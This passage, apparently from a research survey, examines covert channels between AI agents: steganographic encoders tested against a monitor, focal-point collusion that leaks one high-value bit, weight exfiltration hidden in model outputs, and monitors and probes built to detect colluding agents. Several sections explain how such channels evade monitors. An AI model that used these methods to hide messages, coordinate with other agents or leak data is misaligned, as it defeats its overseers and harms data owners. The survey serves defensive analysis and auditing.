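An agent can also signal through the time between its messages. The monitor can defend against this in two main ways. The less demanding way is to hold each message for a random time. This adds noise to the channel but doesn't close it, for the reason Lampson and Shannon gave. An accomplice who sees the same signal repeated can average out the delays.

The stronger defence releases messages on a fixed schedule. If the agent writes faster than the schedule allows, its messages wait in a queue and leave at equal intervals, whatever gaps the agent left between them. In Metere's test, this reduced the measured leak to zero, while rounding the sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the channel open.

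A fixed schedule closes the channel completely only if every slot contains a message. Metere's schedule sets a minimum interval, so a slot stays empty when the agent has nothing to send, and an accomplice can see the gap. With one slot every ten seconds, the choice between a message and silence could carry up to 0.1 bits per second, the Orange Book's threshold for auditing. The monitor can fill empty slots with dummy messages, but operators have to turn this on, and it works only if the accomplice can't tell dummy messages from real ones.

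Fixed-schedule release slows conversations down, so Metere made it an option and not the default.

### Fifteen test encoders

To measure what gets through, Metere built fifteen encoders, each with a matching decoder. An encoder hides random bits in harmless content, the monitor processes the result, and the decoder tries to read the bits from whatever comes out. If X is a hidden bit and Y is the decoder's answer, the leak is the mutual information between them:

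I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

This is 1 bit if the decoder is always right and zero if its answers have nothing to do with the hidden bits.

With a limited number of trials, lucky guesses look like a faint signal, so the estimate tends to come out too high. Metere applies a standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, which subtracts

(*r* − 1)(*c* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2),

where *r* and *c* are the numbers of values that X and Y can take, and *N* is the number of bits tested. For 1,000 bits, this comes to about 0.0007 bits. If the result is negative, Metere records it as zero.

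Metere rejects the common shortcut of calculating the leak from the share of bits the decoder gets right, because the result is almost never exactly zero, even when the channel is closed. A decoder that guessed 51.6% of the bits correctly by luck would appear to receive 0.0007 bits for every bit sent.

The table shows how much of the hidden information the monitor removed. By default, the monitor normalises text and blocks passwords. Most of its other text stages only record what they would have done, unless full enforcement is on.

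| What the encoder varies | Encoders | Removed by default | Removed under full enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible or look-alike characters, order of data fields | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing, punctuation, synonyms, encoded blocks | 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Time between messages | 1 | Not applied | 100% |
| Fine detail in pixel colours | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Order of a batch of images | 1 | 100% | 100% |
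| Average brightness of an image | 1 | Up to 3 bits per image remain | Up to 3 bits per image remain |
| Sounds that people cannot hear | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The filters for images and sound have no separate default setting, so their results are the same in both columns. The result for image order rests on an argument rather than on measured mutual information. The monitor sorts the images by a digital fingerprint of their contents, which replaces whatever order the agent chose.

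Average brightness is the only tested channel that the monitor leaves open with a stated limit. Making every image equally bright would ruin charts and photographs, so the filter adjusts each image's average brightness to the nearest of eight levels. Each image can then carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits through this channel, so a 64-bit key would need at least 22 images. Using only two levels lowers the limit to 1 bit per image but degrades the images more.

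The default setting is much weaker than full enforcement. The monitor flagged the spacing, punctuation, synonym and encoded-block messages in every trial but let them all through intact. Metere reports an average reduction of 60.2% for text and timing under the default setting, although the nine default results in the table average 55.6%. The default is meant to avoid damaging legitimate messages while operators learn what their normal traffic looks like. Until they switch to full enforcement, protection depends on someone reading and acting on the alerts.

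In a separate test, Metere ran 40 trials on each of four encoders based on synonyms, contractions and active or passive sentences. The stage that applies fixed rules removed all the hidden information. Metere did not measure the stage that uses a language model, because its output varies from run to run. He argued that this stage must be stronger because it replaces the sender's phrasing entirely. That is plausible for an ideal paraphraser, but the results of Dineen and colleagues are a reason to test it.

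### From test results to a capacity

Metere concludes that the monitor reduces the remaining capacity to zero on every channel that can be destroyed. The results support only the narrower claim that fourteen particular encoders and their decoders failed. Millen, like Shannon, calculates capacity as a maximum over all the codes a sender could use. A test with one code can therefore show only that the capacity is at least as high as the measured leak. A defender needs an upper bound on capacity, which a zero from this test does not provide.

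The choice of decoder also matters. A decoder that no longer finds the marks it is designed to detect may give the same answer every time. Its output then has exactly zero mutual information with the hidden bits, even if the delivered message still contains traces that a better decoder could read.

Metere's account of the image filter shows that 3 bits is a limit for one kind of encoder, not for the image. The filter removes the finest detail from each pixel's colour, which defeats the encoder in the table and a slightly more careful version of it. Metere concedes that an encoder using somewhat coarser detail would get all its data through, and explains that removing more detail would start to damage the picture visibly. The filter leaves 64 possible values for each of a pixel's three colours, or 18 bits per pixel. An image of 128 × 128 pixels could therefore still carry up to about 295,000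 bits, although one that carried that much would look like random noise.

The text results have similar gaps. Fixed rules can remove only the alternatives that somebody has listed, and the synonym encoders tested only a small part of the choice in how to write a sentence. None of the fifteen encoders uses the methods that come close to the entropy ceiling. Rewriting may well break those methods, because they usually depend on the exact tokens, but this is untested. Metere also lists message length as a possible channel but gives no result for it. The results also do not cover combinations of channels, which in Browne's example revealed information that no single channel carried.

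Metere has a commercial interest in the results because the monitor is part of Enclawed, a product made by Metere's company. Every figure comes from the company's own software. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, presented an earlier version a month before as a way to secure AI assistants in fields such as finance, health care and defence. This does not make the measurements wrong, and Metere invites others to add encoders and repeat the test. Independent attackers who adapted their codes to the monitor would provide much stronger evidence. Dimgba and Williams cite earlier work showing that tests against fixed attacks can make a defence look more robust than it is.

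A defender can set a limit that holds against every code by counting the different messages that could leave the checkpoint, as Lampson did when he proposed a strict format for bills. Suppose agents may send only 16 standard messages, one per slot on a fixed schedule, and may also stay silent. Each slot then has 17 possible outcomes and carries at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. This restriction also limits the agents' legitimate communication to those 16 messages.

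## Why a low rate may not prevent harm

An agent restricted to 16 standard messages can still answer four yes-or-no questions with each message it sends, and the restriction does not control which questions it answers.

Schroeder de Witt bases his argument on the difference between a limit on information (the number of bits a receiver can recover) and a limit on harm (the worst that can happen to the data's owner). He argues that designers often prove a limit on information and assume they have also limited harm. He calls this the strategic confinement problem, after Lampson's problem of running an untrusted program without letting it leak information.

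### From a few bits to the worst fact

In the billing example, a service agent can hide a customer's data in the exact amount of a bill. Schroeder de Witt assumes that the customer cannot close this channel by calculating the bill themselves, perhaps because the billing software is proprietary. The only remaining guarantee is that the total leak cannot exceed the amount of data one bill can hide multiplied by the number of bills.

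He then assumes that the agents are strategic, meaning that each can reason about what the other knows and will do. They also share background knowledge, which makes some choices stand out to both. Game theorists call these choices focal points, or Schelling points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who win a prize if they separately pick the same number from 1 to 100. Random picks would match 1% of the time, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

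The confidential data must also contain a small fact that would do a lot of damage if leaked. If both agents recognise it as the one that matters, they don't have to use any of the channel's capacity to agree on what to send. Picking one yes-or-no question out of 1,024 would otherwise take 10 bits, but if they already agree on the question, the channel has to carry only the one-bit answer.

Schroeder de Witt uses the example of a credit score. Suppose a customer's financial record is 3,000 characters long, or 24,000 bits, and each bill can carry one hidden bit. Sending the whole record would take 24,000 bills, and a single bill would leak about 0.004% of it. He argues that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer the credit score to an arbitrary fragment of the record, so it might leak one of the eight bits that encode a letter in a street name. A strategic agent would use its one bit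 to reveal whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

Evaluators in the 1980s and 1990s assumed that somebody had planted a malicious program, and its author could tell it exactly what to look for. A slow channel could already leak something small and valuable, such as the 64-bit encryption key in Gligor's example. The new danger with learning agents is that nobody has to plant a program or choose in advance which fact to leak.

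A channel between learning agents is also harder to rule out by inspection. The agents have no complete specification to check, and many conventions may work equally well for them. Chance partly determines which one they learn in training, so an outsider who cannot repeat the training generally cannot predict it.

### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang reached part of this conclusion in 1994 with their small message criterion, which takes account of a leaked message's length, timing and accuracy as well as the channel's capacity. They ask, for example, whether it matters if a 10-bit message takes a second or a week to leak, and whether a garbled copy would still be a threat. They credit similar ideas to Robert Morris, a government security veteran who confirmed that people did use covert channels.

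The criterion can change with the sensitivity of the data. Designers can also build systems to meet it. Moskowitz and Kang say their pump, a device that controls the timing of acknowledgements, makes it very difficult to send even the smallest message quickly.

A lender might decide that no outsider should be able to learn the one-bit loan verdict with more than 55% accuracy before the loan is settled. This is more useful than a limit in bits per second because it specifies the event that would cause harm. But someone still has to identify which fact is sensitive, and the criterion doesn't cover what two agents might do together once the message arrives.

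### When low capacity does limit harm

Schroeder de Witt accepts that a limit on capacity can support a conclusion about harm, provided that the designer also establishes at least one of these conditions:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge or other means to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

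The entropy condition works well when the harm is spread over many bits, such as when only the full record would be damaging, but it is much harder to meet for a single answer. If 5% of applicants default, the answer for each one has only 0.29 bits of entropy. The capacity must also be the total over all messages, since a sender can spread one answer over many of them.

Even then, the condition as he states it is too weak. A receiver who cannot learn a fact with certainty may still be able to guess it well. For a question whose two answers are equally likely, a channel that carries at most *C* bits in total leaves the receiver with an error rate *e* of at least the value given by

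h(*e*) = 1 − *C*,

where h is the entropy of a lopsided coin and *e* is at most one half. The table shows the best accuracy that this allows.

| Total capacity | Receiver's best chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.01 bits | 56% |
| 0.1 bits | 68% |
| 0.5 bits | 89% |
| 0.9 bits | 99% |
| 1 bit | 100% |

Limiting the channel's capacity to 0.9 bits keeps it below the entropy of the answer but gives almost no protection. Schroeder de Witt says elsewhere in the paper that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the fact, which is the safer requirement.

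Reducing a channel that far can make the system useless. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which an update goes through only if every user involved votes for it. A high-level spy can signal to a low-level user by voting for or against that user's updates. The system can disrupt the signal by making votes fail at random. With 15 users and no random failures, the spy can send 1 bit per attempted update. If each vote fails 10% of the time, Moskowitz and Kang's formulas give about 0.15 bits per attempt, but an honest user needs an average of 4.9 attempts to complete an update. At a 30% failure rate, the spy can send 0.005 bits per attempt, and the honest user needs an average of 211 attempts.

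The noise has slowed the honest user and the spy by about the same factor, so the spy can still send about one bit in the time the honest user takes to complete one update. This is only one system, and others, such as the pump, can do better, but it illustrates why slowing a channel may not protect a one-bit secret.

### How much a bit is worth

Schroeder de Witt argues that a small leak need not mean a small harm, because the agents choose what to keep according to how much damage it will do. He grants the objection that he has only described compression, since shared knowledge works like a codebook that the agents already own, and Shannon's theory has always allowed senders to use any code.

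Researchers who study quantitative information flow already measure leaks by their value to an attacker. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, consider an attacker who makes one guess about a secret and receives a gain that depends on the guess and the truth. They use an earlier result, the "Miracle Theorem", which gives

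best expected gain with the channel ≤ 2^*M* × best expected gain without it.

*M* is the channel's min-capacity, which is never smaller than its Shannon capacity. The two are equal when the input completely determines the output, and on such a channel one bit can at most double the attacker's expected gain.

The theorem holds for every way of assigning gains, so it covers whichever fact the agents choose to value. This answers Schroeder de Witt's objection that earlier work of this kind fixes in advance what the attacker values, whereas agents can choose for themselves. Alvim and colleagues wanted the theorem to be this general because an analyst may not know what will prove valuable. For example, revealing someone's favourite dish may seem harmless until medical researchers link the dish to a disease.

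The theorem also explains why the same leak can be trivial or disastrous. Doubling the chance of guessing a 64-bit key raises it only to 2 in 2^64, which is negligible, but doubling the chance of guessing a fair yes-or-no answer raises it from 50% to certainty. Alvim and colleagues give the example of 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords and a channel that reveals the password of one user picked at random. For an attacker who wants all the passwords, the channel multiplies the chance of success by 1,024, from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, which is still hopeless. For an attacker who needs only one, the same factor raises the chance from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

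The guarantee requires that gains are never negative, but a failed plot can leave agents worse off. Suppose two agents gain one unit by acting when nobody is watching and lose one unit by acting when somebody is, and that the two cases are equally likely. Without a signal, their best average gain is zero. With a one-bit signal that tells them whether anybody is watching, they can act only when it is safe, for an average gain of half a unit. No multiple of their gain without the signal can therefore bound their gain with it.

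Evaluators also cannot use a noisy channel's Shannon capacity in the formula. If a channel correctly transmits the answer to a yes-or-no question 55% of the time, its Shannon capacity is about 0.007 bits, but its min-capacity is about 0.14 bits.

### Model weights and signals to act

A thief who has captured an inference server is strategic and can agree on everything with an accomplice beforehand. The defender can therefore rely on only one of Schroeder de Witt's conditions, the one about entropy. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, and even a copy compressed a hundredfold is 80 billion bits, so a low rate does limit the harm as long as a small part of the weights is little use on its own.

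The condition holds only until the total leak reaches the size of a usable compressed copy. In the earlier example of a service that re-runs its model to check the answers, reaching that size took two to about 12 days, depending on the compression. The operator has to stop the theft before then.

For colluding agents, the entropy condition can fail with the first message. The harm may come from what they do together, and a single bit can signal whether to do it. Schroeder de Witt traces this idea to the game theorist Robert Aumann, who showed in 1974 how private recommendations can coordinate players' choices. A traffic light works in much the same way, signaling only whether to stop or go because drivers already know the rules and how to drive.

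A limit on the average rate may barely affect a signal that tells agents when to act. If they act on one day in a thousand, chosen unpredictably, the daily choice between acting and waiting has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits. An evaluator who reported the average would have measured it correctly but still missed the day the agents acted.

### Can agents make use of one bit?

Many joint plans need far more than one bit, because the participants have to share information and adapt as they go. The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked it over several days, and Wijk and colleagues counted tens of thousands of messages and files on the agents' board. A strict limit on communication would have seriously hampered that attack.

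*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents in a competitive bluffing game used a private channel to share private information, name targets and give each other directions. But nearly three-quarters of their messages, by a keyword count, contained a pact not to challenge each other's plays, and the colluders' rate of challenging fell from 97.6% to 30.7%. Agents who already understood such a pact could agree to it with one bit. Limiting the channel's capacity therefore protects better against plans that agents must work out together than against plans they already know.

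Agreeing in advance is also difficult. Unless the agents share a convention, the receiver does not know which fact a bit refers to, or whether a 1 means yes or no. Aharon and colleagues tested how well more than 20 language models coordinate without communicating, using questions that researchers had earlier asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched or beat the people, but in the main comparison people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer could depend on culture. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups. These results support Schroeder de Witt's assumption that agents share focal points, particularly when they are copies of one model, but the researchers did not ask the models to settle on a harmful fact.

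Finding a partner is another obstacle. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that without guidance on how to signal, one of three models identified an unknown partner more often than chance, while the other two never did.

Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to grow as agents become more capable. He argues that better monitors help defenders find and slow channels, but that more capable agents can do more with the remaining capacity. But when Aharon and colleagues let two open models reason for longer, coordination did not improve and sometimes got worse. Those models are much weaker than today's best, however, and agents that work together repeatedly can learn a convention instead of guessing it. A defender who relies on agents failing to agree therefore has to test the particular agents in the setting where they will work.

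A defender can also limit what a signal can trigger. In the example of the two agents who act when nobody is watching, the signal's value is proportional to the stakes. An operator who caps payments or requires a person to approve them lowers the stakes without changing the channel. Such limits also help when there is no hidden message to find, because agents can coordinate through true, public statements. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Lying with Truths* with agents that misled other models by publicly posting only accurate fragments.

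This is close to Schroeder de Witt's recommendation to work out what agents could still achieve together using the communication they have left, and to limit the worst result. Ordinary permissions only partly achieve this, because they usually govern one agent or one action at a time. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that harm can come from a combination of actions that are each authorised. For example, a company might let one agent approve suppliers and another pay them, so neither can commit fraud alone. If the two can exchange one bit, the first can approve a false supplier and signal to the second to pay it. An operator has to consider such combinations, and 100 permitted actions already make 4,950 pairs.

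## What an audit can still establish

The official criteria allowed designers to record a covert channel's use when they could neither close the channel nor slow it enough. Gligor calls this deterrence. A planted program can still use the channel, but whoever planted it risks discovery. For this to deter anyone, an auditor must be able to identify from the records each use of the channel, or at least the type of channel, along with the sender and receiver. Nobody should be able to use the channel without being recorded, and the records should not incriminate honest programs.

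The TCSEC required less than this. A system had to "be able to audit" the events that could exploit a known storage channel, but nobody had to turn the auditing on. Gligor concedes that this weakens the deterrent. Developers also had to state the bandwidth of any known storage channel whose use the audit could not detect.

### Why audit records are ambiguous

Innocent and covert uses of a channel often look the same in a log. In the inode table channel, the receiver reads a 1 when it fails to open a file, and the log records an error that points to the full table. But when the attempt succeeds, the log records only that a program opened a file, which is routine. That entry could come from the receiver reading a 0, the sender filling the table, or an unrelated program.

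Gligor's remedy is to record which internal variable each operation changed or revealed. The audit logs of the time had no field for this, though they listed the program, the file, the security levels, the type of operation and whether it succeeded. Even a log with the extra field can leave doubt, because one operation may touch the variables of several channels. Shieh and Gligor published solutions to some of these problems for Secure Xenix in 1990.

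An auditor who has established that someone used a channel can estimate from the log how fast the data flowed, but generally can't find out what the data were. The sender may have encrypted them, and encrypted data look like noise. Gligor considers auditing impractical for some timing channels, including those in the connections between processors and memory, which every program uses constantly.

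### Sampling answers to find a theft

An auditor looking for stolen model weights has better evidence, because re-running the model shows roughly what each answer should have been. If a thief has altered a share *p* of all messages, the chance that *n* randomly chosen messages are all honest is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of messages are altered, checking 460 messages leaves about a 1% chance of finding no altered ones. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that 12,460 checks would find at least 100 altered messages with 99% confidence. Neither figure depends on how many messages the service sends.

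Rinberg and colleagues apply this to a service that sends 1 TB of text a day in 2 KB messages, or 500 million messages. If 1% are altered, checking 0.02% of a day's traffic, or 100,000 messages, finds 1,000 altered ones on average. They plot the share of messages a company would have to check to be confident of finding at least 1,000 altered ones. For 99% confidence, the binomial formula behind their curves gives about 107,500 messages, or 0.0215%, which is about 7.5% more than the number that finds 1,000 on average.

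The required share rises as the thief slows down. The table assumes that altered messages contain nothing but uncompressed weights.

| Share of messages altered | Time to steal 1 TB | Share of a day's messages to check for 1,000 altered ones on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 days | 0.002% |
| 1% | 100 days | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 days | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 27 years | 2% |

Stealing the weights slowly does not reduce the number of messages a thief must alter. Sending 1 TB in 2 KB messages takes 500 million altered messages. An auditor who checked 0.0002% of the traffic throughout the theft would come across about 1,000 of them, though perhaps too late to save the weights. If the thief first compressed the weights by a factor of 100, the total would fall to 5 million altered messages.

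The auditor also has to recognise an altered message. A message full of raw weights would fail the check at almost every token, but one with a single changed token would be much harder to tell from honest noise. At 2 bytes per token, a 2 KB message has about 1,000 tokens. If the check wrongly labels one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous, and these errors are independent, about 9.5% of honest messages will contain at least one such label. A sample of 100,000 honest messages would produce about 9,500 suspects. If a thief had altered 1% of the messages, there would be about 10,400 suspects.

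Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 300, so the auditor could tell from an excess of 900 that something was wrong, but not which messages the thief had altered. This works only if the auditor knows the honest error rate precisely. Even at the maximum of 17 bits per altered token, the thief in this example would need more than 250 years to steal 1 TB.

Sampling does almost nothing to protect small secrets. A single altered message can leak a 64-bit encryption key, and a 0.02% sample would miss that message 99.98% of the time. Rinberg and colleagues argue that unpredictable checks can still deter people, and compare them to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates could never tell whether they were being watched. They add that this works only if being caught has serious enough consequences, for instance because accounts belong to verified customers. Deterrence also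 fails if a thief can take everything at once, as a thief who wants only a key can.

The log must contain enough to identify the suspects, and it must withstand tampering. Rinberg and colleagues suggest tracing suspicious output to the customer, the processor and the software version, which comes close to Gligor's requirement that an audit identify the sender and receiver. They would store a digital fingerprint of every record in a ledger that other systems compare with their own copies. To intrude less on customers' privacy, a company could count suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms and look more closely only when the count for one pseudonym gets too high.

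### What messages alone can reveal

Auditors of agents usually cannot re-run the sender on the same private information. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this matters. In its hypothetical case, a personal assistant that can read someone's health records delegates a routine task to an agent in the cloud. The auditor reads every message and knows exactly how often an honest assistant would send each possible one. But the auditor does not know which private record lay behind which message, since learning that would expose the record.

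Pandey and colleagues proved that an assistant can match the honest frequencies exactly, complete every task correctly and still reveal a full bit of private information. In the earlier example, "Hi" and "Hello" can each still appear half the time when the private record decides which one the assistant uses. If the whole sequence of messages follows the honest pattern, no test of the messages can detect the leak, however many the auditor collects. The auditor can rule out extra leakage only if every possible task either fully dictates the message or already determines the private information.

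Another test used a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on a made-up task in which it read incident reports and told a receiver which of 16 routes to use. One version of the model leaked an unrelated private bit in every message. The receiver recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, while routing accuracy barely fell, from 98.9% with the honest version to 98.6%.

Pandey and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen leaking case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. General-purpose monitors scored 0.49 to 0.50. A monitor with information about how the sender worked scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16. The same monitor scored only 0.54 against a different sender, which was designed to preserve the honest frequencies, although the receiver still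 recovered the bit 97.7% of the time.

The limit on detection given earlier was for a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, states one for monitors that raise some false alarms. Let α be the false positive rate and ε the divergence between honest and colluding behaviour, as defined in the section on agents' messages but with natural logarithms. Then

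share of collusion caught ≤ α + √(ε/2).

In the earlier example of an agent that says "Hi" 60% of the time instead of 50%, ε is about 0.02. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 11% of such cases from one message, and at most 41% from 16 independent messages.

Ghanem's paper also designs a monitor for agents that belong to different organisations, which cannot inspect one another's models. The monitor combines statistics on wording, timing and tool use with a test of whether agents' outputs predict who benefits. The design sets its threshold from honest runs, at a false positive rate of 1% or 0.1%. It would test the monitor against an opponent that keeps changing its code, which addresses a real weakness of tests against fixed codes. But Ghanem labels all the paper's result figures as illustrative placeholders, so they are not evidence that the monitor works.

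### Watching what the receiver does

Even a perfectly disguised message is useful only if somebody acts on it. Anwar and colleagues therefore compare the receiver with a trusted outsider, a model of similar ability that does not know the code. Both attempt a task with and without the message, and the auditor calculates

gap = receiver's gain from the message − outsider's gain from the message.

A positive gap suggests that the message contains something only the receiver can use. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to track coin flips in code words. Reading the coded reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. An outsider trained on the same task without code words gained only about 4 points from reading it, so the gap between the two gains was about 92% of the receiver's gain. That share fell to 29% when the outsider knew half of the code words, and to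 roughly zero when the outsider was an identical copy of the receiver.

The result depends on choosing a suitable outsider and a suitable task. A weaker model may gain more from an ordinary explanation than the receiver does, which can hide a code. Another test, which scrambled the words in some reasoning but left the numbers intact, showed the effect of the task. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to solve the mathematics problem, but rose sharply when it was to spot remarks that existed only in the words.

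A gap of zero does not mean that the message is proper, either. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, and then to decide the loan from the summary. The method is meant to find secret codes, but anyone can read tone, so the outsider predicted the decisions as accurately as the receiver did, at 88%.

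Anwar and colleagues say their method can be used only if the auditor can intercept and replay a message, observe the response without causing real harm, and see the effect during the test. Schroeder de Witt doubts that the last condition will always hold. He says that detection through effects helps only if the effects become visible in time to prevent the damage.

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, looks at what the partner actually does with a message, not at how much it could extract from one. The auditor takes a logged prompt, rewords the suspect message without changing its meaning, and gives both versions to a copy of the partner. A fresh copy of the same model, without the partner's private instructions and notes, receives them too. The score is

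change in the partner's actions − change in the outsider's actions.

If the partner holds its price 90% of the time after the original message and 30% after the reworded one, its actions have changed by 0.6. If an outsider behaves the same way both times, its change is zero, so the score is 0.6. Denamganaï also subtracts the variation that appears when a model answers the same prompt twice.

The experiment used simulated markets, each with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash. In some markets, one seller used a code in the wording of its messages to tell another seller whether to hold or lower its price. The average score was 0.59 with the code alone. When the seller also stated an intention openly, the average was 0.48 or 0.53, depending on whether the statement agreed with the code. In three kinds of market without a code, it was between −0.10 and −0.01.

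By comparison, a language model that read all the sellers' messages reported collusion in 9 of 10 markets where there was none, because honest sellers talked openly about minimum prices. When it read only the suspect seller's messages, it reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets.

These are encouraging results from a narrow test. Each score combines 40 moments from ten markets, so the experiment does not establish how often the method would falsely flag a single pair of agents. A script wrote the coded messages, and the agents did not know about the test. The method also cannot detect a code carried by the choice of what to say, because rewording a message preserves its content. In one group of markets, two sellers had an incentive to collude because they shared a bonus, but they exchanged only neutral messages. The score stayed at zero because they used no code.

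### Looking inside the agents

A company that runs all the agents can also examine their internal calculations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these calculations while a model writes. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested whether probes can identify colluders in committees of three to eight agents, all copies of Qwen3-14B. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, some agents had secret instructions to push the committee towards the option that the evidence did not support. Another 1,900 runs contained no collusion, but many included behaviour that resembled it.

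Before the vote, with a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 86% of the attempts. The best monitor that only read the discussion caught 25%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, measured on a larger set of honest runs, the probe still caught 70%.

Mohsin and Rahman then showed that the probe was mostly detecting the secret instruction. Some agents had received the same instruction plus a note that they had decided to refuse it. The probe separated these agents perfectly from colluders (AUC 1.00), but its AUC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input. An earlier published type of probe could not separate the two groups even with the instruction present.

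The researchers isolated the decision to collude by giving agents identical instructions and letting each one choose whether to do it. A probe trained on those choices caught 45% of the attempts in the main test at a 1% false positive rate, and 24% at 0.1%. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations involved collusion, the probe would raise 45 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones at the looser setting, and 24 correct alarms and about 100 false ones at the stricter setting.

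The timing of a test can also make a monitor look better than it is. A simple rule that flagged any vote for the wrong option had an AUC of 0.99 after the vote, but it could not be used before then. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the wrong option before the vote. These attempts usually failed, but an auditor reading the discussion would have had little chance of noticing them.

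False positive rates may not carry over to a new setting. A threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on committee votes gave 2.5% on code reviews, and a threshold set on code reviews gave 4% on committee votes. One version of the instruction-reading monitor normally caught 87% of collusion attempts, but it caught only 71% when the agents were warned about it and 55% when the colluders were told to avoid it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

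The researchers wrote the instructions that caused the collusion in their main experiments. On released examples from another study, in which agents had begun colluding openly on their own, their probe did no better than chance. A simple classifier based on the words in the messages scored 0.89, because those agents discussed their plans in plain language. An auditor therefore still has reason to read the messages.

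### Posing as a collaborator

An overseer can also pose as a fellow conspirator to see how an agent responds. Schroeder de Witt argues that this test stops working once agents can authenticate their messages and so prove who they are. An agent that expects proof of identity will ignore an impostor, so the overseer learns nothing from its silence. He sees this as an awkward trade-off because authentication also protects agents against fraud, and several proposals for governing them rely on it.

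The argument is strongest when the agents belong to different organisations. An operator who controls the receiving agent does not have to impersonate anyone, and can replay a genuine message, with its credentials intact, to a copy of that agent. The comparison that Anwar and colleagues propose works on such messages. Denamganaï's method has more difficulty because it alters the message, and its threat model excludes colluders who authenticate their messages. A partner that rejected the altered message might still change its behaviour in a revealing way, but the experiment did not test this.

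Pandey and colleagues offer an answer that doesn't require the auditor to fool or detect anybody. In their routing task, a trusted program reads each message, works out which of the 16 routes it names, and passes on only a standard message for that route. The receiver makes the same decisions as before. The sender can now leak the private bit only by naming a wrong route, so the leak is limited by how often it does so. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every correct route, the information that leaks beyond what the task reveals is at most

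2 × the share of messages with a wrong route.

With 1.4% of the messages naming a wrong route, the limit is 0.028 bits per message, even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. By the formula in the previous section, a receiver could guess the bit correctly from one message at most about 60% of the time, though repeated messages about the same fact could reveal more. The limit depends on the error rate, so an auditor has to know the correct routes for a sample of tasks to calculate it.

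### What an auditor could certify

Auditors can support the claim that a listed channel stays under its limit if they trust the log and the equipment. Suppose an auditor re-runs 100,000 randomly chosen answers from the service that sends 1 TB a day and finds no alterations. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.003% of the answers contain alterations the check would detect. That is at most 15,000 answers a day, or 30 MB, and stealing 1 TB at that rate would take about 90 years. But by the earlier estimate, the differences that the check tolerates could hide up to 5 GB a day, more than 150 times as much, so an honest auditor would have to certify the larger figure.

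The claim that the list of channels is complete needs different evidence, because measuring one channel gives no information about another. An auditor can certify that analysts searched a particular description of the system using a particular method. For a sealed cluster with one outgoing cable, the description can be short and a physical inspection can support it. Agents with many shared tools are harder to cover, as OpenAI's package store showed. Dineen and colleagues found that agents with no shared history or prior agreement can form a channel while they work, so a list drawn up beforehand may miss it.

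No published test can certify that no collusion occurred, because agents may collude without a hidden message, and a hidden message may follow exactly the same pattern as honest messages. An auditor can report only what a given monitor would probably have caught. If one conversation in 100 involves collusion and Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe performs as it did in their test, a conversation that raises no alarm has about a 0.56% chance of involving collusion, down from 1% before the check.
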